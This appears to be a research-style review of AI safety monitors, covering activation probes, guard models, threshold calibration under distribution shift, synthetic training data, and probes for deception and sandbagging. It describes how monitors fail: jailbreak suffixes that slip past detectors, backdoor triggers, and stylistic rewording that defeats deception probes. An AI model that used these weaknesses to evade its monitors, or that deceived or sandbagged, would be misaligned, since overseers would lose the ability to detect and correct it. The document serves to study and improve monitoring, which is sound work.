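# Safety monitors under distribution shift: training and calibrating on more than one synthetic dataset

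## Monitors, thresholds and distribution shift

A safety monitor scores an AI system's inputs, outputs or internal states and flags those that look harmful or risky. Developers add monitors to large language models because determined users can get past a model's training to refuse harmful requests. A monitor for questions about chemical weapons may block the reply, while one on a coding agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, may pause the work and alert a person.

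Developers must choose the examples a monitor is trained on and the score at which it raises an alarm. They often make both choices using conversations that a language model wrote for the purpose and a tidy collection of harmless prompts, which differ from the traffic the monitor later handles. This difference, called distribution shift, can cause a monitor that looked nearly perfect in testing to raise far too many false alarms or hardly any true ones. The obvious remedy is to train and calibrate on more than one dataset, but this takes more work and does not always succeed.

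### Kinds of monitor

An activation probe is a small classifier that reads the activations of the monitored model, the internal numbers that the model computes as it processes each token (a word or piece of a word). Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe the construction. They run labelled prompts through the model, store the activation vector of every token at one middle layer, and fit a classifier to the stored vectors. The simplest version has one weight vector w and one constant b. For a text of n tokens with activation vectors x₁ … xₙ, the score is

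σ( (w·x₁ + … + w·xₙ)/n + b ),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The monitored model computes its activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no cost. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, estimate that a probe on every layer of Google's Gemma 3 27B takes fewer than a million arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion.

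A guard model is a separate language model that labels text as safe or unsafe. Developers can update or recalibrate it without changing the assistant it protects. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), Astroware AI's report on its own guard model, notes this advantage. Llama Guard (2023) was trained on a fixed list of risks, such as violence and self-harm. Users can prompt it to check for other risks, but *DynaGuard* (2025) describes its ability to handle topics unrelated to toxicity as limited.

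The third option is a prompted language model, a general-purpose model that receives an instruction together with the text to judge. It needs no training examples. Kramár and colleagues append the user's request to a fixed detection prompt and take the verdict from the model's answer, so there is no threshold to set. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) derives a score by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to two continuations, one calling the case high-stakes and the other low-stakes. Both methods require running a second large model on all traffic, which according to Kramár and colleagues can double the cost of the service if the second model is about as capable as the first.

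Which kind of monitor detects most depends on the test. In *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025), probes on Gemma 3 27B outperformed two prompted OpenAI models and two guard models on the test set of WildGuard, a collection of harmful and harmless prompts. But when McKenzie and colleagues trained probes on synthetic data and tested them on unfamiliar data, the largest prompted models outperformed the probes.

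### From examples to alarms

A developer begins by collecting examples and labelling each one harmful or harmless. Fitting a classifier to them yields a score for any new text. The next step is the threshold, the score above which the monitor raises an alarm. Choosing it from data so that an error rate stays within a budget is calibration. (The word has another sense in statistics, making scores match true probabilities.) Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, write the common rule as a quantile:

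τ = Q₁₋α { s(x) : x in C }.

Here C is a set of harmless calibration prompts, s(x) is the score of prompt x, and α is the budget, the share of harmless prompts that may set off an alarm. With 200 prompts and a budget of 5%, the rule leaves the ten highest scores above the threshold. The rule uses only harmless prompts, but other developers also use harmful ones. For example, Kramár and colleagues pick the threshold that minimises a weighted sum of false alarms and misses.

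How many false alarms a developer can tolerate depends on what an alarm does. In the system that Cunningham and colleagues built to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5, a probe checks every exchange, and its alarm only sends the exchange to a second classifier that needs more compute. Over one month in a trial that ran alongside the live service, the probe escalated about 5.5% of production traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal. A false alarm from the probe uses only some extra compute, so the developer can accept a false-alarm rate that would be intolerable if each alarm blocked a user.

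### Why the examples are usually synthetic

Checkervarty (2026) writes in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* that training data for probes is "almost always synthetic", because labelled conversations are scarce for the concepts that developers most want to monitor. Hardly anyone asks a chatbot for help with a nerve agent, so a random sample of traffic could contain millions of conversations and no such request. Privacy also limits the use of real conversations. Kramár and colleagues, who work at Google, could use its traffic once personal details were removed, but few outsiders have that option.

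Some harms have not occurred, or not in a form that anyone can label with confidence. The standard example is strategic deception, in which a model tries to create a false belief in order to get something. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently call deceptive or honest, because the label depends on what the model believes and wants. Researchers therefore construct cases, for instance by placing a model in a fictional scenario that encourages lying, but it remains unclear whether the model is then deceiving anyone or playing a role.

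Language models can write training data quickly. *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (2026) uses 50,000 two-message conversations about chemical harm. A language model wrote them from a constitution, a document that defines which requests count as harmful. The assistant's replies came from a model without the usual refusals, and a filter removed any that remained.

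Synthetic data has recognisable faults. When McKenzie and colleagues asked GPT-4o for high-stakes and low-stakes requests, the results relied on particular words to signal the stakes. The researchers then had the model invent situations first and write requests for each in varied tones, lengths and languages. They also removed samples that a simple word-counting classifier could sort by words such as "minor" or "trivial". *HaloGuard 1.0* describes freely generated prompts as lexically clean and uniform in style, which inflates apparent accuracy and leaves a gap between them and real traffic. It also says that many synthetic sets contain too few hard negatives, which are harmless cases that closely resemble harmful ones, such as a novelist's question about poison. *BARRED* (2026) says that guard models trained purely on synthetic data are limited by a lack of diversity and by wrong labels,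 which occur because the generating model also assigns the labels and makes mistakes.

### Error rates and AUROC

The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless cases that set off an alarm. The detection rate, or true-positive rate (TPR), is the share of harmful cases that set off an alarm, and the miss rate is the share of harmful cases that don't. Raising the threshold lowers both the FPR and the TPR.

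AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't depend on a choice of threshold. It is the chance that a random harmful case scores above a random harmless one, so 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 is what random scoring would give. Because AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, most of which no operator would use, it can make a monitor look better than it would be in practice. McKenzie and colleagues' best-performing probe design had a mean AUROC above 0.95 on their development datasets. On the test datasets, at a false positive rate of 1%, their best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases, and the best language model they compared it with caught 55%.

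Suppose, for example, that the scores of harmless requests follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that harmful requests score 3 higher on average with the same spread. A budget of 1% puts the threshold at 2.33, because 1% of harmless scores lie above that value. Out of a million harmless requests, 10,000 set off an alarm, while 75% of harmful requests exceed the threshold. The difference between a random harmful score and a random harmless one has mean 3 and standard deviation √2, so the AUROC is Φ(3/√2) = 0.983, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal.

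### What can shift

Statisticians studied the problem long before language models, under the name dataset shift. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) traces the idea of covariate shift to a 2000 paper by Shimodaira. In 2012, Moreno-Torres and colleagues organized the field's competing terms, and *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) gives their definitions. In this section, X is the text and Y is its label.

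In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes, but the correct labels for any given input, described by P(Y | X), stay the same. For example, users might start pasting in long legal contracts. The contracts are still harmless, but the monitor has never processed one, so nobody knows in advance how it will score them.

In prior probability shift, the share of harmful cases, P(Y), changes, but the distribution of inputs within each class, P(X | Y), does not. The FPR and the detection rate therefore stay the same, because each is measured on only one class, but the fraction of alarms that are real changes. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, the example monitor produces 75 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones per million requests, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are real. If attacks rise to one request in 100, 43% of its alarms are real.

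For the same reason, any score that a developer reads as a probability becomes inaccurate when the share of harmful requests changes. A request that scores 2.33 in the example is about 12 times as likely to come from the harmful class as from the harmless one. On a test set that is half harmful, like the balanced ones of McKenzie and colleagues, that request has a 92% chance of being harmful. In traffic with one harmful request in 10,000, the chance is about 0.1%. *Shift Happens* (2021) gives the standard correction, which applies Bayes' theorem with the new class shares and works as long as those shares are known.

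In concept shift, P(Y | X) changes, so the same text should get a different label. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives the example of a sudden change in loan policy. For safety monitors, the policy can also differ between customers. A message about firearms may break the rules of a children's tutor but be routine for a hunting shop. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* presents guard models that take a developer's written policy as part of their input. A probe fitted to one set of labels doesn't take the policy as input, so it has to be retrained when the policy changes.

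These categories are less distinct in real traffic than in their definitions. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) points out that covariate shift and prior probability shift can overlap unless one adds further assumptions. A new group of users usually changes both the topics and the share of harmful requests.

### Ranking failures and threshold failures

How to repair a monitor depends on whether its ranking or its threshold has failed. In a ranking failure, harmful cases no longer score above harmless ones, so no threshold can separate them and the monitor needs different training data or a different design. In a threshold failure, harmful cases still score higher but the threshold is in the wrong place, so moving it is enough.

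Shifting the scores of the example while leaving the threshold at 2.33 shows how differently the measures respond.

| What changes | FPR | False alarms per million harmless requests | Detection rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.0% | 10,000 | 75% | 0.983 |
| Harmless scores rise by 0.5 | 3.4% | 34,000 | 75% | 0.961 |
| Harmless scores rise by 1.0 | 9.2% | 92,000 | 75% | 0.921 |
| Harmful scores fall to mean 2 | 1.0% | 10,000 | 37% | 0.921 |
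| All scores rise by 1.0 | 9.2% | 92,000 | 95% | 0.983 |

False alarms grow much faster than the shift because the threshold sits in the tail of the harmless scores, where a small increase in scores pushes many more cases over the threshold. The effect is larger with a stricter budget. With a budget of 0.1%, the threshold would be 3.09, and a rise of 1.0 in the harmless scores would multiply false alarms by 18 instead of 9.

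AUROC captures little of this. It falls to the same 0.921 whether the harmless scores rise by 1.0 or the harmful scores drop by 1.0, but the first shift causes far too many alarms, while the second causes the monitor to miss most attacks even though the alarm count looks normal. When all scores rise together, AUROC does not change, but false alarms increase ninefold. Only the threshold is wrong in that case, and moving it to 3.33 restores both original rates. The same change helps less when only the harmless scores have risen by 1.0. It brings the FPR back to 1%, but detection falls to 37% because the two groups are closer together and the ranking is worse.

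*SpecGuard* (2026) reports a detection failure that comes almost entirely from the threshold. The paper's detector looks for backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, and scores each query by an acceptance rate that measures agreement with the model's own next-token predictions. Even without a trigger, agreement is high on structured tasks such as arithmetic and coding, but lower and more variable on open-ended summaries, so a threshold set on one kind of task works poorly on another. The score still separates triggered queries from clean ones, with an AUROC of 0.874 on news summaries, the hardest domain. The paper recommends keeping the detector and recalibrating it on representative traffic.

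Real scores can also give much worse detection than normally distributed scores with the same AUROC. Tehabsim and colleagues tested MTK, a detector that compares a prompt's internal representations with stored harmless and malicious examples. They used SAA jailbreaks, which add a string of characters to a prompt to get round a model's refusals. On Llama-3-8B, MTK had an AUROC of 0.918, but with a threshold that flagged 3.2% of harmless prompts, it caught only 0.2% of the attacks. Two equally wide normal distributions with that AUROC would have given about 55%. The attack scores were bunched above those of most harmless prompts but below the threshold. An activation probe on the same model and attacks had an AUROC of 0.586. Recalibration can't fix that, because the probe's scores barely rank attacks above harmless prompts.

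Accuracy, which many studies still report first, does not show whether a monitor has stopped ranking harmful prompts above harmless ones or whether its threshold no longer suits the data. *False Sense of Security* (2025) found that probes with more than 98% accuracy on familiar data lost between 15 and 99 percentage points on other data, and concluded that the probes had learned superficial patterns. That may well be right, but accuracy is measured at a single threshold, so it would also collapse if the scores of a set of harmful prompts had all fallen below that threshold together, even with the ranking intact. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) first checks whether there are enough harmless cases to set a threshold, then checks separately whether harmful cases stand out at low FPR and whether the threshold carries over to new data.

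### Why a test from the same generator shows none of this

Suppose a developer has a language model write 10,000 labelled conversations, trains a monitor on 8,000 and tests it on the other 2,000. Both parts share the same instructions, habits of phrasing and idea of what a harmless request looks like. In the worked example, the test scores would again centre on 0 and 3, and the test would again give an FPR near 1% and a detection rate near 75%, regardless of what users send. More test conversations would only make those two estimates more precise. The test does detect a monitor that has memorised its training examples. However, applying its result to deployment requires exchangeability, the assumption that calibration cases and future cases could swap places without changing their joint distribution. A dataset from a single source contains no evidence about whether that assumption holds.

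*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026), a study of text-similarity guardrails for AI agents, tested a monitor both on replies that shared the calibration templates and on replies that did not. For each of two models, Luna and Sol, its calibration rule chose a threshold that produced no alarms on 192 legitimate replies. There were again no false alarms on the test replies that shared the calibration templates. On replies built from new request templates and new source formats, the monitor flagged 15 of 192 for Luna (7.8%) and 69 of 192 for Sol (35.9%). If those replies had come from the calibration distribution, a threshold above all 192 calibration scores would have produced about one false alarm per model on average. Templates and formats changed together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. The lack of false alarms in the shared-template test is not in itself a good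 result, because the same strict threshold also missed all 13 cases it was supposed to catch.

Kramár and colleagues deliberately test their threshold under distribution shift. They choose it on ordinary harmless prompts unrelated to coding and test it on ones that are all about coding.

A shift can also make a monitor flag less traffic. Cunningham and colleagues set thresholds to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and two of their systems then refused 0.073% and 0.038% of production traffic. Users will not complain about fewer refusals, but refusal counts alone are not enough to tell whether the traffic was milder or the monitor less sensitive. If every score in the worked example fell by 1.0, false alarms would drop from 10,000 per million to about 440, and detection from 75% to 37%.

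## Synthetic data for high-stakes, harmful-reply and instruction-following probes

Probes trained only on synthetic conversations can rank real ones well. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes to recognise high-stakes interactions, in which a model's output could have serious real-world consequences, such as a chatbot giving medical or investment advice. GPT-4o wrote the roughly 8,000 training messages. The probes had an AUROC above 0.99 on other messages from the same generator, and a mean AUROC of about 0.916 on six outside datasets, which include chats, medical records and tool use. In their workshop abstract, McKenzie and colleagues give the mean as above 0.91 and call this robust generalization.

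Other concepts transfer less well. Checkervarty trained similar probes for three concepts and found that a probe for whether a reply follows the user's instruction needs several times as much synthetic data as a high-stakes probe. Most of the difference arises because the probe learns little about one way of disobeying an instruction from examples of another.

### The high-stakes probes

For the training set, GPT-4o invented pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, that shared a topic, type of user and kind of possible harm. One pair involves teachers, students and permanent damage to the environment. In the high-stakes version, a class discovers that a chemical plant is dumping waste into the sea, and in the low-stakes version, pupils are losing interest in a composting project. GPT-4o had to make the two messages for each pair as similar as possible, with the same tone,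 language, length and format. The set covers four tones, four languages (English, French, German and Hindi), lengths from about 20 to 200 words, and five formats.

This pairing makes it hard for a probe to rely on anger or length. Vocabulary was harder to control. A classifier that only counts words reached 88.9% accuracy on the training data, using words such as "crisis" for high stakes and "whiskers" for low stakes. A similar classifier did much worse than the probes on the outside datasets, so the probes had learned more than vocabulary.

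The probes read layer 31 of the 80 layers in Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. Each gives every token a score w·xᵢ, and the six designs differ in how they combine the scores. The mean probe averages them. Three others keep only the highest score, the score of the last token, or the highest average over 40 consecutive tokens. The softmax probe takes a weighted average in which high-scoring tokens count for more:

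score = a₁(w·x₁) + … + aₙ(w·xₙ), where aᵢ = exp(w·xᵢ/5) / Σⱼ exp(w·xⱼ/5).

The attention probe works similarly but learns a separate vector for the weights. The mean, softmax and attention probes performed best, probably because the stakes often depend on the whole conversation.

The test datasets differ from the training messages in length as well as content. The training messages were single turns, and messages from the same generator averaged 99 tokens.

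| Dataset | Contents | Test cases | Mean length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH-RLHF | Chatbot conversations | 2,984 | 276 |
| MT Samples | Transcribed medical reports | 604 | 785 |
| MTS Dialog | Doctor–patient conversations | 86 | 328 |
| ToolACE | Synthetic tool-use conversations | 734 | 804 |
| Mental Health | Social media posts | 540 | 170 |
| Aya Redteaming | Prompts meant to elicit harmful behaviour | 1,513 | 23 |

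The probes' AUROC was 0.95 on Anthropic HH-RLHF and 0.90 on Aya Redteaming. They did worse on Mental Health than almost every language model in the comparison. They raised false alarms there on short messages without context, such as "What's the schedule?", but the researchers could not fully explain the poor result. On ToolACE, the probes missed many cases where the stakes depended on the setting. For example, looking up a stock price is usually routine, but the stakes are high when an agent supplies live trading information to a financial company.

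Wiryadi (2026) tested a different shift by translating the evaluation datasets into Indonesian, a language absent from the training data. Mean AUROC fell by only about 0.01, from 0.905 to 0.896 for probes on Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.897 to 0.887 for probes on Gemma 3 12B. Translation changes the wording but keeps the situations, so this is a milder test than switching to a new type of conversation.

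A few real examples removed much of the remaining error. For the four of six datasets that had separate development data, McKenzie and colleagues continued training the probes on labelled examples from the dataset they were about to test. They report that mean AUROC rose from 0.91 to 0.94 with 32 examples and above 0.97 with 256, which beat every language model they compared. The synthetic data remained useful, because probes trained on the 256 real examples alone did worse. However, half of the added examples were high-stakes. If one conversation in 1,000 is high-stakes, a developer who samples traffic at random has to label about 128,000 conversations to find the 128 high-stakes examples in a set of 256.

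GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test data, so the probes may have learned GPT-4o's idea of high stakes. McKenzie and colleagues checked 20 examples per dataset by hand. They agreed with GPT-4o on 87% of them, more often than they agreed with each other (78%). On Aya Redteaming, where many prompts require cultural knowledge, the figures were 75% and 58%. A high AUROC on that dataset partly reflects agreement with GPT-4o on questions on which people disagree.

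### How much data each concept needs

Checkervarty compared three concepts: whether a situation is high-stakes, whether a reply could harm someone who follows it, and whether a reply does what the user asked. For the high-stakes concept, he reused the first four datasets in the table above. The four harmful-reply datasets cover personal dilemmas, decisions by an AI in an institutional role, dangerous requests and everyday chat. Each of the six instruction datasets covers one type of failure: refusing a harmless question, contradicting a document the user supplied, giving a biased answer, exaggerating, and two versions of answering an earlier question instead of the current one.

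Nine of these ten harmful-reply and instruction datasets pair each user message with one good and one bad reply. A probe that only recognises topics would therefore have an AUROC of 0.5 on them. Two language models had to agree on the labels, and Checkervarty says that 30–40% of these examples were also verified by hand.

Four language models wrote the training data, each producing 600 conversations per concept with each of two prompts. The general prompt contained a definition of the concept and one example. The detailed prompt also described the kinds of conversation in the evaluation datasets. All the replies are off-policy, meaning they come from models other than the monitored one. Checkervarty then trained softmax probes on Google's Gemma 3 27B with between 10 and 590 of these conversations, using eight random draws for most sample sizes.

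The next table gives the range across the four generators with detailed prompts. A curve levels off at the dataset size beyond which no further doubling raises AUROC by more than 0.01.

| Concept | AUROC with 80 examples | AUROC with 590 examples | Levels off at |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes | 0.911–0.925 | 0.926–0.948 | 110–170 examples |
| Harmful reply | 0.802–0.892 | 0.857–0.907 | 110–350 examples |
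| Instruction following | 0.602–0.803 | 0.710–0.932 | 350 or more examples |

Two of the four instruction-following curves were still rising at 590. Random variation between draws can shift a levelling-off point by about one tested size, so the difference between 110 and 170 means little. The gap between high-stakes and instruction following is much larger.

Averages over datasets also hide weak spots. With 590 examples, the high-stakes probes reached 0.980 on medical reports, 0.969 on chatbot conversations and 0.964 on doctor–patient dialogues, but only 0.820 on tool use. A developer who wants to monitor an agent should give the tool-use score more weight than the mean.

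General prompts worked much worse for instruction following, with a mean AUROC of 0.71 at 590 examples. When Llama-3.3-70B generated the data from a general prompt that omitted the relevant failures, AUROC peaked at 0.778 with 80 examples and then fell to 0.712 with 590.

To separate how quickly a probe learns from how well it eventually performs, Checkervarty fitted each learning curve with the function

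A(n) = L + (U − L) / (1 + (n/m)⁻ᵏ).

Here A(n) is the AUROC with n examples, L is the starting level, U is the level the curve approaches and k is the curve's steepness. At n = m the probe has made half its total gain, so Checkervarty calls m the half-gain size. The median m was 22 examples for high-stakes and harmful replies and 164 for instruction following. Individual estimates are rough, and on a third of the curves that showed a clear gain, the 95% interval for m spans more than a factor of ten.

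Across four monitored models, the concept and the evaluation dataset together accounted for 42–45% of the variance in log m, while the generator, the monitored model and the level of prompt detail together accounted for less than 10%. Checkervarty concludes that the amount of data needed depends mainly on what the probe monitors. That holds across concepts, but within instruction following the generator explained as much of the variance as the dataset did. The generator also made a large difference to performance there, with 590 examples and detailed prompts giving an AUROC of 0.932 for data from DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 0.710 for data from Nemotron-3-Ultra.

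On the three smaller monitored models, Qwen3-8B, Mistral-NeMo-12B and Llama-3.2-1B, the concepts kept the same order but the sample sizes changed. Ten of these models' eighteen curves were still rising at 590 examples, and the instruction probe on Llama-3.2-1B barely learned anything. A developer therefore can't assume that the figures of 110 and 350 examples apply to another model.

### The coverage test

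Instruction following had six evaluation datasets and the other concepts had four, so one might expect it to need more data simply because a mixed training set contains fewer examples of each kind. Checkervarty tested this by treating each evaluation dataset as one kind of conversation and labelling every training example with its kind. Taking unjustified refusals as the target, the procedure is:

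1. Train probes on increasing numbers of refusal examples and test them on the refusal evaluation dataset.
2. Repeat this with training examples from all six kinds.
3. Repeat it with the refusal examples removed from the mixture.
4. Train a probe on refusals alone and score it on examples of the other five kinds from the same source.

The ratio R is the half-gain size of the mixed set divided by that of the target kind alone. R is 1 if all kinds of example are equally useful, and 6 if only refusals help with refusals, because five of every six examples in an evenly mixed set then don't help. G is the gain in AUROC without the target kind divided by the gain with it. The transfer AUROC, T, comes from step 4.

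Checkervarty ran the test on synthetic conversations and again on examples from the development sets, which come from the same sources as the evaluation data. He calls these examples real, although some of the sources, such as ToolACE, are synthetic. The values below are medians, so the columns do not divide exactly.

| Concept and training source | m, target kind only | m, mixed kinds | R | G | T |
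|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes, generated | 7 | 8 | 1.2 | 95% | 0.98 |
| High-stakes, real | 12 | 16 | 1.5 | 95% | 0.87 |
| Harmful reply, generated | 7 | 18 | 2.1 | 90% | 0.86 |
| Harmful reply, real | 9 | 20 | 2.5 | 76% | 0.75 |
| Instruction following, generated | 11 | 117 | 5.3 | 67% | 0.80 |
| Instruction following, real | 17 | 75 | 4.7 | 51% | 0.59 |

Probes for all three concepts learn at similar speeds when the training examples match the target. On generated data, the half-gain size for instruction following is then 1.6 times that of the other two concepts, but it rises to about ten times when the examples are mixed. Checkervarty attributes 79% of this gap, measured on a logarithmic scale, to poor coverage between kinds. On real data, the share is 66%.

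Transfer between datasets can also be one-way. A probe trained on real examples of unjustified refusals performed near chance on the other instruction datasets, but probes trained without any refusals still achieved 85% of the usual gain on the refusal dataset. The refusal-trained probe likely learned to recognise the stock phrases of a refusal, which doesn't help it detect that a reply contradicts a document.

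The result may depend on how Checkervarty divided the concepts. The high-stakes datasets differ in setting, but GPT-4o labelled all of them for the same property. The instruction datasets differ in what counts as a failure, so "instruction following" may be six concepts rather than one. Checkervarty replies that the kinds differ as much in situation and conversation shape under all three concepts. For each kind, he also computed the direction in activation space that separates its two classes, and these directions were about equally unrelated under each concept. This is evidence against the high-stakes kinds being near-duplicates, but it doesn't show what would happen with six settings that all contain the same instruction failure. Testing that would help to separate the two explanations.

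The ordering is also based on three concepts and the work of one independent researcher. Checkervarty has released the datasets, generated examples and fitted curves, so others can check the result.

### Running the transfer test without deployment traffic

Only the transfer AUROC can be measured before a developer has any traffic. To measure it, the developer lists the kinds of conversation the monitor should handle, has a language model write positive and negative examples of each, and labels each example with its kind. The developer then trains a separate probe on each kind and scores it on the others. Low scores mean that a probe trained on one kind does not work well on the others, so the training set needs enough examples of each.

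For K kinds, Checkervarty converts the result into an estimate of R:

R ≈ 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T).

R is 1 when transfer is perfect (T = 1) and K when transfer is no better than chance (T = 0.5). The half-gain size for the mixed set is R times the half-gain size for a single kind, which was between 7 and 17 in the medians above.

For the generated instruction data, K = 6 and T = 0.80, so R is about 3. Multiplying R by 11 examples predicts a half-gain size of 33, far below the measured median of 117. For the real data, R is 5.1 and the predicted size is 87, close to the measured 75. The estimated R was within a factor of two of the measured R for 12 of 14 real datasets but only 8 of 13 generated ones. Half of the possible gain is also a low target for a safety monitor. Under the fitted function, reaching 90% of the gain takes nine times as many examples as reaching half if k = 1, and three times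 as many if k = 2.

The estimate from generated data is too low because the probe's training and test examples share a generator. Checkervarty also tested the probes trained on one generated kind on the evaluation datasets for the other kinds. Their median AUROC was 0.80 for high-stakes, 0.73 for harmful replies and 0.66 for instruction following, compared with 0.98, 0.86 and 0.80 on generated examples. The three concepts ranked in the same order, but the high-stakes score was no longer near perfect. A low transfer score on generated data is therefore a useful warning, because the probe fails even with the generator's style held constant, but a high score is much weaker evidence that the probe will work on real traffic.

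Checkervarty's experiments did not fully reproduce the conditions facing a developer without traffic. He decided when to stop training the probes, including those in the generated transfer test, using labelled development data from the same sources as the evaluation datasets. A developer without traffic would have to use held-out synthetic examples instead. Checkervarty used synthetic examples this way for the probes trained on real examples, which performed well, but that does not show how probes would perform if both training and stopping relied on synthetic data.

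The score is also too coarse for deciding how much of each kind of data to include in the training set. It ranked the three concepts correctly, but within instruction following it had almost no correlation with how much data each dataset needed. It also can measure transfer only between the kinds on the developer's list.

### Breadth and depth

Checkervarty's results refine the common advice to spend a data budget on more kinds of examples instead of more examples of each kind. He cites 2024 work by Liu and colleagues in which truthfulness probes trained on 10 examples per dataset were as accurate as those trained on 800. For instruction following, training clearly needs several kinds of examples, since leaving out the target kind reduced the gain by a third on generated data and by half on real data. But each kind included also needs its own examples.

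Extra kinds are nearly redundant for high-stakes probes on average, but not for every dataset. Probes trained without tool-use examples made only 68% of the usual gain on ToolACE, the dataset on which they already performed worst. Detailed prompts, which list all four kinds, also raised mean AUROC by 0.03 to 0.11 over general prompts at 590 examples. Checkervarty therefore advises including every kind regardless of the concept and using the transfer test only to decide how many examples of each to generate.

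Using several generators also adds breadth, but its value followed a different pattern, and more synthetic datasets do not help if they all leave out the same failures. Combining the general-prompt datasets from all four generators raised AUROC on high-stakes from 0.884 to 0.933, even though the curves for individual generators had mostly flattened. In a smaller version of the experiment, with 50 examples per generator, combining them made little difference for harmful replies. For instruction following, the combined set did worse than Llama-3.3-70B's examples alone on four of six datasets.

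Adding breadth or depth to a synthetic training set does not make up for examples that represent their kind badly. With only generated examples of the target kind, the median curves approached an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.96, depending on the concept. With real examples, every dataset reached at least 0.99. Better prompts helped more than larger sets. Checkervarty had Claude Opus 5 read examples from six of the evaluation datasets and write five different generation prompts for each. On one dataset, AUROC differed by 0.23 between the best and worst prompt. Another approach had language models search for conversations that the probe misclassified and add them to the training set. This raised AUROC by 0.12 for instruction following, 0.05 for high-stakes and less than 0.01 for harmful replies, but it never beat the best ordinary synthetic set.

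Some of the remaining errors may be in the test labels. On the everyday-chat dataset for harmful replies, probes trained on generated data reached only 0.736 with 590 examples. When Claude Opus 5 reviewed contested examples from this dataset, it rejected about a sixth of the labels, mostly because they described the user's request rather than the assistant's reply. Probes trained on real examples from the same source reached at least 0.99, so the labels appear to follow a consistent rule, but not the one given to the generators.

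All of these comparisons use AUROC on datasets with equal numbers of positive and negative cases, and the high-stakes datasets also leave out ambiguous cases. Checkervarty calculates AUROC separately for each dataset and then averages. A probe that ranks cases perfectly within each dataset would therefore have a transfer AUROC of 1 even if it scored routine medical reports higher than dangerous chats, and no single threshold would then work for both. Some of the balanced test sets are also too small to check strict alarm budgets. MTS Dialog has only 43 low-stakes conversations, so a single false alarm means an FPR of 2.3%.

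## Probes for deception and other behaviours defined by intent

A high-stakes request is usually recognisable from its words, but a lie may not be. Whether "I do not know the answer" is a lie depends on whether the model has the answer. Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, also depends on what the model knows and is trying to do. A developer training a probe for such behaviours therefore has to decide who or what should write the training replies, and under what instructions, as well as which topics to cover. Checkervarty's coverage test varied the kind of conversation, but other models wrote the replies.

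### On-policy and off-policy replies

Kirch and colleagues (2026) trained probes for eight behaviours and compared four kinds of training replies. Three kinds are on-policy, meaning that the monitored model writes them itself. Natural replies show the behaviour without any encouragement, incentivised replies come from situations that give the model a reason to behave that way, and prompted replies follow an explicit instruction, such as an order to lie. The fourth kind is off-policy, meaning that the model only processes replies it did not write.

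Probes for behaviours visible in the text, such as refusal, transferred much better from off-policy replies than probes for deception or sandbagging. This is probably because refusals contain much the same phrases whoever writes them, so a probe can learn those phrases from another model's refusals. But a model's activations when it processes someone else's lie may not resemble its activations when it lies itself.

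Changing the domain (the subject or task) reduced performance even more than changing the source of the replies. Kirch and colleagues conclude that a developer without on-policy data from the right domain should use off-policy data from that domain rather than on-policy data from another.

Natural examples of deception and sandbagging are hard to obtain, so Kirch and colleagues tested probes on incentivised replies instead. Off-policy probes that worked on incentivised replies also tended to work on on-policy data generally. Because the deception and sandbagging probes transferred poorly to incentivised replies, the researchers predict that they may also fail in real monitoring. This prediction extrapolates from other behaviours, but any developer who can build a scenario that gives the model a motive to misbehave can run the same test.

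Luikham (2026) compared prompted and incentivised deception in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*. Each scenario contained a fact and a user's question about it. In the instructed set, the system prompt told the model to be honest or to deceive. The scenarios in the other set contained an incentive but no such instruction, and GPT-4.1 Mini judged which replies were deceptive. Luikham calls these replies spontaneous, but they are incentivised in the sense used above. Balanced accuracy in the table is the average of the detection rate and the share of honest replies that the probe does not flag.

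| Training replies | Test replies | Balanced accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed | Instructed | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Spontaneous | Instructed | 0.980 | 0.999 |
| Spontaneous | Spontaneous | 0.934 | 0.981 |
| Instructed | Spontaneous | 0.893 | 0.918 |

Spontaneous deception was harder to detect even for probes trained on it, which explains part of the gap between 0.980 and 0.893. Probes trained on instructed deception still lost more, and they reached 0.893 only when trained on the last token of the prompt and used to score the reply. When Luikham trained classifiers to tell fabrication, omission and honesty apart, those trained on instructed replies identified only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of omissions. The study tested one model on scenarios written by GPT-5 mini, but its results suggest that developers should spend effort on incentivised examples even if instructed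 ones are easier to make.

### Near-perfect probes and changes of style

Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, tested how much a probe trained on instructed lies depends on the model's writing style. Four Gemma 3 models (1 to 27 billion parameters) answered 1,000 factual questions under two system prompts, one requesting honest answers and the other false ones. Probes on the last token of each reply had an AUROC of at least 0.998. Kumar then had the models write in eight styles, such as pirate, Shakespearean, robotic and sarcastic, and scored 200 honest and 200 deceptive replies in each.

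Mean AUROC across the styles fell to 0.652 for the 1B model, 0.759 for 4B, 0.609 for 12B and 0.485 for 27B. Kumar attributes the poor result at 27B to better instruction following. The larger model adopts the requested style more completely, which removes the small differences in wording that the probe had learned to use.

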